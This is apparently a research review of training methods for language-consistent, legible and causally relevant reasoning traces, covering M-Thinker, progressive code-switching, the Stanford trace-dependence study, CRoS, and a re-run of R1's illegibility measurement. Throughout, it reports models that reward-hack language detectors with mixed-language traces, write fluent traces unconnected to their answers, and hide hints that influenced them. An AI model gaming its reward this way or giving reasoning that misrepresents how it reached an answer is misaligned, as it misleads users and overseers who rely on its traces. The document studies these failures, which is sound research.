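Training covered Japanese, Korean, French, Portuguese and Thai, and went as follows:

1. The researchers translated English mathematics questions into the five languages and had DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated R1, answer them. They fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 responses that were correct and passed the language check.
2. They sampled eight outputs for each remaining question and kept questions on which some outputs, but not all, were correct and passed both checks. They paired each question with one of the model's correct English traces.
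3. They ran GRPO on 3,000 questions per language, using the full reward.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 with the newly trained model, which supplied fresh questions and fresh English references.

Two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, went through both rounds. A third, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, had only one.

### Results on MMATH and PolyMath

MMATH has 374 mathematics problems, mostly from competitions, in ten languages. The table gives averages for the five training languages. The last column is the share of responses that were correct and passed the language check.

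| Model and training | Passes language check (%) | Correct (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 8.3 | 58.6 | 6.9 |
| 7B, cold start only | 14.1 | 54.9 | 10.7 |
| 7B, correctness reward only | 0.0 | 65.9 | 0.0 |
| 7B, soft language reward | 76.0 | 56.6 | 43.1 |
| 7B, M-Thinker round 1 | 99.2 | 57.2 | 57.0 |
| 7B, M-Thinker round 2 | 98.3 | 63.7 | 63.3 |
| 1.5B, before training | 6.0 | 34.8 | 3.9 |
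| 1.5B, correctness reward only | 0.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B, soft language reward | 0.0 | 46.8 | 0.0 |
| 1.5B, M-Thinker round 1 | 99.2 | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| 1.5B, M-Thinker round 2 | 99.5 | 42.7 | 42.5 |
| 4B, before training | 0.0 | 77.5 | 0.0 |
| 4B, question restated | 96.4 | 71.4 | 68.8 |
| 4B, M-Thinker round 1 | 99.7 | 71.6 | 71.2 |

PolyMath, which gives harder problems more weight, shows the same pattern. The 7B model's consistency rose from 19.6% to 97.5% in the training languages, and its weighted accuracy rose from 31.3% to 36.7%. For the 1.5B model, consistency rose from 13.5% to 99.3% and accuracy from 15.6% to 20.7%.

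These gains don't rule out a tradeoff between language consistency and accuracy. Part of the improvement over the original model comes from extra training in mathematics, so the better comparison is with models that had the same training but no language reward. After one round on the same questions, these correctness-only models scored almost 9 points higher than M-Thinker at 7B and 14 points higher at 1.5B. M-Thinker's second round narrowed those gaps to about 2 and 7 points, but the correctness-only models did not get a second round. *Think Natively* claimed in its preprint that the method "almost overcomes" the tradeoff, but claims in its final version only that the method mitigates it.

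The 4B model lost 6 points of accuracy. The researchers suspect that it had learned to translate each question into English and reason in English, and that their training disrupted this habit. Without that training, starting the model's trace with a restatement of the question in the target language gave almost the same accuracy and 96.4% consistency.

Without the language check in its first round, the 1.5B model reasoned entirely in English on the non-English training questions and answered 50.2% correctly. With the check but no alignment reward, it was 99.2% consistent and 31.7% correct. The check therefore lowered accuracy by about 18 points, and the alignment reward recovered about 4 of them. Skipping the cold start left consistency at 99.2% and lowered accuracy by only 2 points, so the strict reward did not depend on readable examples here.

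### A Thai trace full of Chinese and English

For *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained their own version of M-Thinker on Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Its traces were supposed to be in the target language but often contained many Chinese and English words.

In one example, a Thai question asks for the probability that the reciprocal of a random odd number below 2010 has a terminating decimal. The trace gets the right answer, but it writes "เพราะถ้า n มีตัวประกอบอื่น" ("because if n has another factor") and then "不满足 condition" ("does not satisfy the condition"), so a Thai reader misses the sentence's conclusion. The trace also contains a few Korean words. Yet langdetect identified the response as Thai with a probability of 0.9999995, which measures the detector's confidence in classifying the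 whole text, not the proportion of Thai in it.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to how the two rewards interact. The alignment reward is higher for traces that reach the same intermediate results as the English reference, and the model is better at reaching those results in English or Chinese. To pass the language check, a trace needs only enough Thai for the detector to label the whole text as Thai. Suppose a correct trace entirely in Thai matches 60% of the English results, and a correct mixed trace matches 90%. If both pass the check, they earn 1.6 and 1.9, so training favours the mixed one.

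Their main evidence is that a softer language reward based on the same detector largely worked when they used it without an alignment reward. But that comparison changes both the strictness of the check and the presence of the alignment reward. A correct response loses only 0.1 of its reward if it fails the soft check, but all of it if it fails M-Thinker's, so gaming the strict check raises the reward much more. Training with the strict check alone and then examining the traces closely would separate the two causes.

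M-Thinker's original results hint that the alignment reward does play a part. Arabic was not among the training languages, so the language check never applied to it directly. After the first round, the 1.5B model passed the check on 33.3% of Arabic questions when trained with both rewards, compared with 73.9% when trained without the alignment reward. This evidence is only suggestive, because Spanish and Vietnamese, also absent from training, stayed near 99% either way, and the researchers report only one training run of each version.

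### Raising the share of target-language lines

Wang and colleagues propose progressive code-switching, which begins by fine-tuning the model on mixed-language traces, the kind of text DeepSeek filtered out of its cold-start data. They create these by translating a random 30% of the lines in each English trace into the target language. This requires only a small translation model, with no stronger reasoning model to write traces and no judge during reinforcement learning.

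They measure language line by line. After removing formulas, langdetect labels each line, and the score is the share of lines in the target language. Lines with no natural language don't count. Reinforcement learning then uses a threshold that rises in stages:

- A response with a faulty format or excessive repetition earns 0.
- A well-formed wrong answer earns 0.1, whatever its language.
- A correct answer earns 1, or 1.1 if its share of target-language lines reaches the current threshold.
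- The threshold starts at 10%. Every 40 updates, it rises by 10 percentage points if at least 90% of the correct, well-formed responses meet it, up to a maximum of 95%.

A correct English trace therefore always scores higher than a wrong Thai one, and the model has time to learn each level of mixing before moving to the next. When the researchers replaced the threshold with a bonus proportional to the share of target-language lines, the model switched languages faster but was less accurate throughout training. This result is relevant to DeepSeek's word-share reward, which also rewards every small increase.

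The table shows results on MMATH, averaged over the same five languages. The last column counts responses that were correct and had at least 90% of their lines in the target language.

| Model and training | Correct (%) | Lines in target language (%) | Correct and consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, correctness reward only | 32.9 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 4B, soft language reward | 26.8 | 93.3 | 20.2 |
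| 4B, M-Thinker method | 35.2 | 86.4 | 23.4 |
| 4B, progressive code-switching | 33.0 | 97.5 | 32.3 |
| 8B, correctness reward only | 40.0 | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| 8B, soft language reward | 31.8 | 98.2 | 30.2 |
| 8B, M-Thinker method | 38.8 | 93.6 | 34.0 |
| 8B, progressive code-switching | 38.3 | 97.6 | 37.1 |

The M-Thinker versions were slightly more accurate, so progressive code-switching's lead comes entirely from consistency, and its size depends on the cutoff. If only 80% of a response's lines must be in the target language, the 8B M-Thinker version is marginally ahead, 38.2% to 37.9%. At 95%, it trails, 22.9% to 34.3%. On a second benchmark, the mathematics questions in MMLU-ProX, progressive code-switching led on the combined measure, 71.0% to 52.5% at 4B and 77.1% to 66.1% at 8B, again with similar accuracy.

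The comparison favored progressive code-switching because the researchers trained it directly on the share of target-language lines and then scored both methods on that share, using langdetect to label the lines each time. Their copy of M-Thinker also started from different models and fine-tuning data than the original. Its outputs were limited to 4,096 tokens in training, while the original's limit was at least 16,384.

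The researchers checked whether their own model was gaming the line count by packing English into a few very long lines. Its longest lines were longer than M-Thinker's in every language. In French, for example, they averaged 223 tokens, compared with 145 for M-Thinker. But DeepSeek-V3, used as a separate detector, found mixed languages in only 0.7% to 1.6% of those lines. This is good evidence that the model wasn't gaming the count this way, though the check doesn't cover foreign words scattered through the shorter lines.

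### How much of the consistency is real?

The best evidence about the original models comes from the M-Thinker researchers themselves. For the final version of *Think Natively*, they had people read 20 responses per language from the round-2 models and record whether each one mixed languages.

| Model | Japanese (%) | Korean (%) | French (%) | Portuguese (%) | Thai (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
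| 1.5B, mixed responses | 30 | 45 | 15 | 10 | 55 |
| 7B, mixed responses | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 25 |

Langdetect classified 99.9% of the 1.5B model's Thai responses as consistent, but readers found language mixing in 11 out of 20. The researchers call the small model's mixing "minor" and conclude that the detector guided training without significant reward hacking. That conclusion is too generous for the 1.5B model but fair for the 7B model in four of the five languages, although finding no mixed responses among 20 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%.

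If mixed responses are correct as often as single-language ones, these rates lower the 1.5B model's combined score from 42.5% to about 31% and the 7B model's from 63.3% to about 60%.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2026), in *AdaMame*, got much worse figures when they independently tested the released 1.5B checkpoints on MGSM-Rev2, a corrected set of school arithmetic problems in several languages. Their measure combines the share of traces in which every line is in the right language with the share of those traces that contain no foreign words. In the training languages, the original distilled model scored 51.9%, while M-Thinker scored 0.3% after its first round and 0.1% after its second. By a simpler count, 92.1% of M-Thinker's traces after round 2 contained more than one language, compared with 52.0% of the original model's.

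The 0.1% almost certainly overstates the problem. One flagged line fails an entire trace, and M-Thinker's traces averaged about 5,900 characters, nearly five times as long as the original model's. If a detector wrongly flags one line in 100, a clean trace of 100 lines fails 63% of the time. Even on English questions, where models rarely have a reason to mix languages, M-Thinker scored only 54.4%. In French it scored 0.2%, although human readers saw mixing in only 15% of its French responses to other problems. But false alarms don't easily explain why its Thai score fell from 64.0% before training to zero, and the readers also found frequent mixing in Thai.

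The near-perfect consistency does not hold up at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, it probably does for French, Portuguese and Japanese, less certainly for Korean, and not for Thai. No one has applied a line-by-line measure to the original 7B model, and the human check did not include the 4B model.

The human check was necessary because M-Thinker used langdetect to filter the cold-start data, select the training questions, compute the reward and score the finished model. A mixed-language trace that langdetect misclassified as consistent could earn a reward, enter the next update and then count as a success in the final results. Because reinforcement learning can make a detector's rare mistakes common, its accuracy on ordinary text offers little reassurance. Ki and colleagues found their detector, Lingua, 99.2% accurate on existing reasoning traces, but the models that produced those traces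 had not been trained with rewards for output the detector accepts.

Scoring with a different detector helps if it doesn't make the same mistakes. Having a few people read 20 responses per language takes little effort compared with training, and it exposed a problem that did not show up in the automatic score at all.

A trace can pass every language test and still contain bad reasoning. To train their own model, Ki and colleagues had GPT-5 nano write traces in the five languages and kept only those with a correct answer and the right language. They then had GPT-5.5 judge 1,000 traces per language, and it found a wrong or invented intermediate step in about 87% of them. Such a high rate may mean that the judge was very strict or that the result was mislabelled. If it is even partly right, the filter let through many traces with faulty steps.

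## Puzzle tasks: whether seed traces make the answer depend on the reasoning

A trace can be in the right language and free of mistakes and still have no effect on the answer. The model may compute its answer from the question alone and then write text that looks like reasoning, which no language check would detect.

The most direct test is a Stanford University study by Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. It measured how far small models' answers depend on their traces. It also tested whether fine-tuning on a few explicit example traces, called seed traces here, before reinforcement learning changes this dependence.

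### Causal importance and sufficiency

Causal importance is how far the model's answer depends on its trace. To measure it, the researchers cut the trace off after its first $k$ tokens and make the model answer at once. They record $p_k$, the probability the model now gives to the answer it reached with the full trace, and compare it with $p_T$, the probability after all $T$ tokens:

$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}\big(\text{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

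JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the original answer or some other answer. With base-2 logarithms, the divergence is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1.

The invented traces below have only four cut points, to keep the arithmetic short. The divergence between probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 is about 0.53.

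| When the model settles on its answer | $p$ at 25% | $p$ at 50% | $p$ at 75% | $p$ at 100% | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trace begins | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Halfway through | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.13 |
| At the very end | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.40 |

The score therefore also depends on when the model reaches the answer. A model that finds it halfway through the trace and spends the rest checking it scores a third as much as one that finds it in the last line, although both may have needed their reasoning equally.

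Sufficiency is whether a reader given only the trace can recover the answer. A second model, GPT-4o mini, acts as the verifier. It reads the trace once with the question and once without, and reports the answer that the trace leads to:

$$\text{SR} = \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(t') = \hat{y}(q, t')\big]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $t'$ is the trace after a program has deleted exact copies of the answer, and $\hat{y}$ is the verifier's reply. The score is 1 if the verifier gives the same reply both times and 0 otherwise.

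One puzzle involves rotating a small matrix clockwise by 810 degrees. A baseline trace in the study reduces this to a 90-degree turn and outlines a plan to transpose the matrix and reverse the order of its rows. A verifier with the question can follow this plan, but one without it doesn't have the matrix, so the trace should score 0. Another trace includes the transposed matrix before reversing each row, which is enough for a verifier without the question to finish.

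The first trace is also wrong, since reversing the order of the rows turns the matrix the wrong way. Sufficiency doesn't directly penalise this, because it compares the verifier's two replies with each other and not with the correct answer. In another respect, the measure is stricter than a user would need, because someone who asked about a matrix already has it and can follow a trace that doesn't repeat it.

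### What outcome-based training did on 40 puzzles

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, an instruction-following model with 3 billion parameters, on each of 40 tasks separately. The tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, and included ciphers, small sudokus, matrix operations and geometry. The researchers used GRPO with rewards for correct answers, 20,000 examples per task and traces of up to 1,024 tokens.

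Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17, often while accuracy rose. At the end of training, 18 tasks had a causal importance below 0.1. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

Some of the resulting traces are fluent but contain no reasoning. On mini sudoku, the model restates the rules, says it will deduce the missing numbers, and ends the trace there. Because every word is English, DeepSeek's language reward would give the trace the maximum score of 1.0. Llama-3.2-3B, trained the same way on another number puzzle, ended up producing traces that consisted only of the words "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its prompt.

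These models may not have needed to reason. To check, the researchers trained more copies to answer without writing a trace. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these copies were on average about 5 points more accurate than the models that wrote traces. On tasks where either score had ended high, the models that wrote traces were 18 points more accurate. So a model can learn a task even if its answers don't depend on its traces, but a user who reads those traces as the model's working will be misled.

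Results differed on the hardest level of the MATH competition problems, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. This fits the pattern of large accuracy gains and suggests that outcome-based training can improve traces when the model can't solve the problems without them.

Even there, a high score doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The researchers illustrate the improvement with a sample trace for a problem about the area between two V-shaped lines. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and its area is 4.5. The trace describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), whose area is also 4.5. A verifier could calculate 4.5 from the triangle's base and height with or without the question, so the trace could get full marks for sufficiency even though it describes the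 wrong shape.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift*, another ICML 2026 paper, also finds that any improvement in traces depends heavily on the training data and that better reasoning performance does not imply more transparent traces. It attributes the gains it found mainly to less varied outputs and closer attention to the prompt, and less to stronger reliance on the trace.

### Training on 0 to 512 seed traces

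For the main experiment, the Stanford researchers chose eight tasks on which both scores had ended near zero, including mini sudoku, counting the 1s in a binary number, and matrix manipulation. They asked OpenAI's o3-mini, a much stronger reasoning model, to demonstrate each solution as a teacher would to a student, with clear intermediate steps and computations. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these traces and applied the same reinforcement learning as before. They fine-tuned only on the text of the trace, without the separate final answer, so that the model would learn how to work through the problems more than it learned particular solutions.

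The table shows approximate scores at the end of reinforcement learning.

| Seed traces | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 0.3 without seed traces, while the models with larger seed sets kept improving and finished between 0.5 and 0.63. On matrix manipulation, the model that started from 64 seed traces wrote out the matrix after each operation instead of paraphrasing the instructions. A smaller 1.5-billion-parameter model also scored higher on both measures after training on 8 or 64 seed traces.

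The scores generally held or rose during reinforcement learning, when the model was no longer imitating examples. A reward for correct answers alone could in principle have undone the effect of the cold-start data. The seed traces plausibly prevented this by changing what the reward acted on. If a model writes out each matrix and then copies the last one as its answer, a mistake in the steps produces a wrong answer, so rewarding correct answers also favours correct steps. If the trace contains no actual working, the same reward can only improve the model's guess. GRPO also needs some good traces to reinforce, and without examples this model rarely wrote any.

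However, the reinforcement learning was short. With batches of 128, one pass through 20,000 examples takes fewer than 160 updates, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for thousands of steps. The experiment can't show whether 64 traces would still have an effect after that many steps.

The sufficiency result is less surprising given that o3-mini was prompted to write traces that a verifier could follow to the same answer. Qwen was therefore imitating text written to score well on this measure. Some of the gain may also come from copying the question into the trace, as the matrix example does in its first step. Causal importance is stronger evidence because the prompt did not include an instruction to write traces that would influence the student's answer, and the student could in principle have learned to write tidy steps and ignore them.

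The comparison with R1 is also limited because R1's seed traces were mostly R1-Zero's own solutions in a conversational style, while the Stanford traces came from a stronger model and were meant to make every step explicit. The study did not compare the two styles. Its result supports using examples with explicit steps, but a more natural tone or a consistent language might not make the answer depend any more on the reasoning. The study also used small models and puzzle tasks, which were chosen because scores on them had so much room to rise.

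There was also no control in which the model trained on o3-mini's solutions without the reasoning. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with Llama-3.2-3B in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*. They fine-tuned it on 43,500 mathematics questions, using either long reasoning traces or only the final solutions, and then applied reinforcement learning with scarce or unreliable rewards. The models trained on traces produced more responses in which the reasoning supported the answer, and they improved more on new problems. The advantage was greatest when the model had already been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. A language model judged whether the reasoning supported the answer, so the measure is closer to sufficiency than to causal importance.

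*Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports contrary evidence. Supervised fine-tuning of Mistral-7B weakened the link from trace to answer and strengthened the direct link from instruction to answer. The paper also found no significant difference in these links between an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 using about 800,000 samples. These results may be compatible with Stanford's, because the Mistral comparison concerned fine-tuning in general, without a small set of step-by-step traces, and DeepSeek gave the distilled Qwen model no reinforcement learning after fine-tuning. Still, training on many readable traces evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will rely on its own traces.

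### Rewarding the two properties directly

Seed traces require a stronger model or people to write them. The Stanford researchers also tried adding one of the two scores to the reward:

$$r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad r = r_{\text{outcome}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

Weights of 1.0 worked best. Rewarding either property generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed close to that of outcome-only training. On tasks where the model initially got almost no answers right, the extra rewards did not reliably help because, unlike seed traces, they contain no information about how to solve the puzzle.

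The obvious way to game the sufficiency reward is to copy the question into the trace. To check for this, the researchers rescored the traces after removing paraphrases of the question. The gains remained, so copying can't explain all of them. The rewards also made traces more likely to contain concrete steps and calculations, but the wording became less varied than after supervised fine-tuning.

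Some published samples are less reassuring. In a puzzle about swapping digits until a string of 0s and 1s alternates, a model trained for causal importance fills two lists with apparently arbitrary numbers and answers 557. Such a trace could score well under the formula, because nothing before the last line makes 557 likely. The reward also applied whether or not the answer was correct. In another sample, the model trained for sufficiency adds two hexadecimal numbers and then gives an answer unrelated to their sum.

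In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both rewards on another model, Gemma-3-4B, and found that the causal-importance reward could backfire. They gave this reward only for correct answers and trained on two kinds of puzzle, working out relationships between people and filling in number grids. Average trace length fell from 1,890 tokens with the outcome reward to 316, and the share of steps that a judge model considered informative fell from 52% to 31%. On five unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, accuracy was 34.2%, compared with 41.8% for outcome-only training and 37.0% before training.

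Their explanation is that the model can raise its score by leaving out useful information. If little in the trace points to the answer, the model is close to guessing, and its answer is likely to change wherever the trace is cut.

The effect of the causal-importance reward depended on the training puzzles. When the researchers trained only on number grids, the reward raised accuracy on unfamiliar puzzles from 39.2% to 43.4%. When they trained on five kinds of game, it lowered accuracy from 40.8% to 39.2%. Training on number grids with the sufficiency reward gave 43.8%, 2 points above outcome-only training. On a test with five times as many problems, however, it gave 40.6%, compared with 43.6% for outcome-only training.

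The researchers also checked whether the traces revealed outside influences on the answer. They added a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is 7, and looked at cases where the model switched to that answer. Models with outcome-only training acknowledged the hint in 18.8% of these cases. The sufficiency reward lowered this to 13.3% and the causal-importance reward to 10.7%. So training a model to depend on its trace, as measured by cutting the trace, can make the trace a worse guide to why the model gave its answer.

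Yu, Chen and colleagues propose a reward based on shuffling the lines of a trace instead of deleting them. A correct response earns more if shuffling makes its answer less likely, which indicates that the order of the steps matters. Traces stayed long, averaging 1,762 tokens, and the model acknowledged hints in 34.0% of cases. Accuracy on the larger test was 44.9%, slightly above outcome-only training. But the model also followed misleading hints more often and was less likely to decline questions that had no answer. The researchers suggest that a model that relies more on its trace also carries mistaken assumptions from the trace into its answer.

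Deleting a reasoning trace can also change a model's decision by putting the model in a different mode, even if the content of the trace made no difference. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) describes this problem in a model that decides whether to speak up in a group conversation. The model, Qwen3-8B, can run with or without a trace. When it should have stayed silent, it interrupted 23.2% of the time with a trace and 98.9% of the time without one. Mendi and Bent also replaced the reasoning with neutral filler, which helps to separate the effect of the mode from that of the content. They then trained a version with a 30% bonus for correct decisions that changed when they truncated the trace. Any improvement in its decisions over the original model's was within the variation between training runs.

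### Does the answer depend on a trace in another language?

None of these experiments varied the language of the trace. A language-consistency reward would be of limited use if a model's answer did not depend on the Thai or Japanese text it wrote. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested how far answers depend on the trace in 11 languages. They used an opening sentence to steer existing models into each language, so the results may not carry over to models trained with a language reward.

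One test changed a number in the last sentence of a trace for a school arithmetic problem, then let the model give its final answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the wrong number for six of the languages.

| Model | English | German | French | Japanese | Chinese | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 56 | 57 | 46 | 62 | 71 | 59 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 14B | 26 | 50 | 54 | 63 | 54 | 62 |
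| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 12 | 43 | 46 | 57 | 59 | 61 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 70B | 24 | 26 | 34 | 31 | 7 | 56 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The researchers conclude that models rely on their traces more in languages other than English. The results for the two larger distilled Qwen models fit that conclusion well, but the 7-billion-parameter model relied on its trace about as much in English as in German, and the Llama model copied the wrong number least often in Chinese. Qwen3 32B copied it at most 7% of the time in these languages. The researchers suspect that its training data included the test problems and that it had memorized the answers.

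Following a wrong number shows that a model depends on its trace, but this isn't entirely good, because the model can do it by copying the last line without using the earlier steps. The larger distilled models may resist the error in English because they can redo the calculation from those steps, and they may be less able to do this in Thai.

When the researchers removed the last third of each trace instead, English no longer stood out. The 32-billion-parameter distilled model lost 26 percentage points of accuracy in English, 30 in German and Japanese, 22 in Thai and 14 in Chinese. In Telugu its accuracy rose 22 points, from about 18% to 40%, so the end of the trace had been causing wrong answers.

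Swapping traces between languages gives clearer evidence that their content matters. The 14-billion-parameter distilled model solved 38% of the Telugu problems with its own Telugu traces, but 87% when given the Chinese traces for the same problems. Giving it Telugu traces for the Chinese questions lowered its accuracy from 87% to 40%. For this model, at least, a trace in the user's language strongly influenced the answer, so poor reasoning in that language led to wrong answers.

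## DeepSeek-R1's traces under a legibility judge: a disputed measurement

R1 was trained with both remedies, so the readability of its traces tests what the two can achieve together. In one outside experiment, a judge model rated a fifth of R1's traces on hard science questions as badly illegible, which suggested that the remedies had achieved very little. But when the experiment was repeated on another company's servers, R1 produced no such traces.

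### One test, two hosting companies

The original figures come from Jose's 2025 paper, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*. The forum writer nostalgebraist describes and repeats the experiment in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. In the experiment, R1 answered the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond three times each, without the answer choices, which makes the questions harder. GPT-4o then rated the illegibility of every trace, with higher scores for less legible text.

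R1 is too large for most researchers to run themselves, so both experiments used OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting companies. All of Jose's requests went to a host called Targon. By the time of the re-run, Targon had stopped offering R1, and only Novita and Azure still did. Azure's responses often stopped before giving a final answer, apparently because they had reached a length limit, so nostalgebraist used only Novita.

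| | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Traces scoring 3 or above (%) | 79.3 | 33 |
| Traces scoring 7 or above (%) | 20.3 | 0 |
| Correct answers (%) | 36.6 | 40.5 |
| Partly correct answers (%) | 23.1 | 30.8 |
| Incorrect answers (%) | 40.3 | 28.8 |

The Targon percentages are nostalgebraist's calculations from Jose's files. The paper put 29.4% of traces in the worst group, a figure nostalgebraist could not reproduce from any of the published runs. The difference between Targon and Novita is large with either figure.

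No Novita trace scored above 5, and only three scored 5. The judge faulted those three for confusing chemical notation, convoluted compound names and repetition, which a chemist might also find in a student's rough work.

### Why the server was probably at fault

The worst Targon traces contained a different kind of text, such as "different fates takeoffwhetherdenumg products", which nostalgebraist calls "token soup" because it looks almost as if the model had picked tokens at random. In nostalgebraist's experience, R1 produces this text on badly configured servers, in its answers to users as well as in its traces. That suggests a malfunction, since R1 would have no obvious reason to use a private reasoning language in its answers.

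A malfunction should also make the model worse at its task, and R1 did do worse on Targon than on Novita. With about 300 responses per host, the 3.9-point difference in correct answers could be chance, but the 11.5-point difference in incorrect answers is less likely to be. Of the roughly 60 Targon traces that scored 7 or above, 42 led to wrong answers. About a third of the remaining Targon traces also did, which is not far above Novita's 28.8%, so most of the extra errors were in responses with gibberish traces.

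Hard questions might have caused both the gibberish and the errors. To check this, nostalgebraist picked out the questions on which Targon's three traces averaged 7 or above. Targon's R1 answered these questions wrong 78% of the time, compared with 48% for Novita's. Selecting questions by Targon's worst traces probably exaggerates the gap, but R1 could evidently answer some of them when it wrote readable text.

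Jose had earlier suspected the opposite fault, that the readable traces came from an altered model. He remembered that the hosts with readable traces were the ones that labelled their R1 as quantized, meaning its weights were stored at lower precision to save memory. But his own settings had requested an 8-bit version from Targon, and Novita also served an 8-bit version, so quantization doesn't explain the difference.

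Jose called the re-run "pretty convincing" in the comments on it and accepted that his paper lacks good evidence for some of its claims. He should have tested how well each host's R1 performed instead of relying on the hosts' labels. He had also heard from others that the judge gave inflated illegibility scores to some traces that were readable but hard to follow. A separate forum post, *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, also reports trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and describes limitations of using a language model as the judge.

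Jose defended some of his conclusions, arguing that illegible text could still help a model reach an answer, even if readable text would help more. In one test, he took 100 samples for each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, though the correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others. He thought his results for Qwen models probably depended less on the host, but he wasn't confident. In reply, nostalgebraist agreed that the re-run had not tested whether R1 would have done just as well if it had stopped when the gibberish began.

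DeepSeek's own service had stopped offering R1, so nobody could compare either host with an official version. The re-run therefore shows only that Targon's R1 was worse than Novita's. But a hosting error is very unlikely to make a model both clearer and more accurate, so the Novita figures are the better guide to R1.

These results don't show how much the language-consistency reward and cold-start data contributed. Measuring that would require running the same test on R1-Zero, using a server known to work properly.

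### Nearly full marks from another judge

Emmons and colleagues also found R1 highly legible. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade traces from five models on difficult questions, including GPQA and AIME. R1 averaged 99.2% of full marks for legibility and 98.1% for coverage, or completeness. With the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge, R1 scored 97.8% and 97.0%.

Among the five models, the judge detected a foreign language only in R1's traces, which occasionally switched into Chinese. These switches must have been rare, because R1's average score of 99.2% means that at most about 1.6% of its traces scored 2 out of 4, the mark for a mixture of languages. No trace from any model scored lower than 2.

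This test is fairly undemanding, though. A trace can get full marks for legibility even if its reasoning is confused or irrelevant to the answer, as long as a person can follow it. All five models scored above 97%, so the scores do little to distinguish them. The coverage scores are somewhat more informative, since the judge found that some R1 traces lacked most of the necessary calculations.

Emmons and colleagues also graded only traces that led to correct answers, to avoid penalizing a model for being confused by a question it couldn't solve. The same filter would have removed 42 of Targon's roughly 60 worst traces, and with them most of the evidence that something was wrong. It also excludes wrong answers, whose traces matter most to someone trying to catch mistakes.

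### Can a weaker model use the trace?

Gemini 2.5 Pro gave GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, a legibility score of 99.7%. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, which tests whether a trace helps a weaker model solve the problem, ranked GPT-OSS-120B 11th out of 12.

The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, collected 84,396 traces by giving 12 models the same 7,033 problems. These came from MATH, GPQA and the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The measurement then went as follows:

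1. Take a trace that led to a correct answer and cut it off after every third sentence, which gives a series of longer and longer openings.
2. Give a weak model the problem and one of these openings, and let it continue. The weak models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B.
3. Record whether the weak model gets the right answer.
4. Average the results over all the openings.

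The researchers call the result first-order transfer utility:

$$\text{FOTU} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \mu(x)$$

Here $X$ is the set of cut points, from 2% to 100% of the trace, and $\mu(x)$ is the share of problems that the weak model solves after reading the first $x$ per cent. With four cut points, a trace that brings the weak model's accuracy to 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% scores 0.5, while one that leaves it at 10% for the first three points and raises it to 90% at the last scores 0.3.

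This favours traces that are useful early, whereas the Stanford researchers' measure of causal importance is highest when the answer emerges at the end. A trace could also score well by stating its answer early and then checking it at length, so the researchers recalculated the scores using only openings in which the answer had not yet appeared. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which had ranked first overall, dropped to sixth on MATH and ninth on GPQA. R1 had ranked third on all three tests. It stayed third on MATH and rose to second on the other two.

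Three of the 12 models have a known connection to the remedies. R1, tested in its updated 0528 version, comes from the recipe that combined them. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by fine-tuning on R1's filtered traces. Magistral-Small comes from Mistral, which has used a language reward. The table compares these three with Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. Its last two columns come from a second experiment, in which Phi-3-Mini judged whether a complete trace was correct. They show the share of each model's wrong traces that Phi-3-Mini caught, on problems that most of the models had failed.

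| Model | Accuracy (%) | FOTU rank | Tokens per MATH trace | Wrong MATH traces caught (%) | Wrong GPQA traces caught (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
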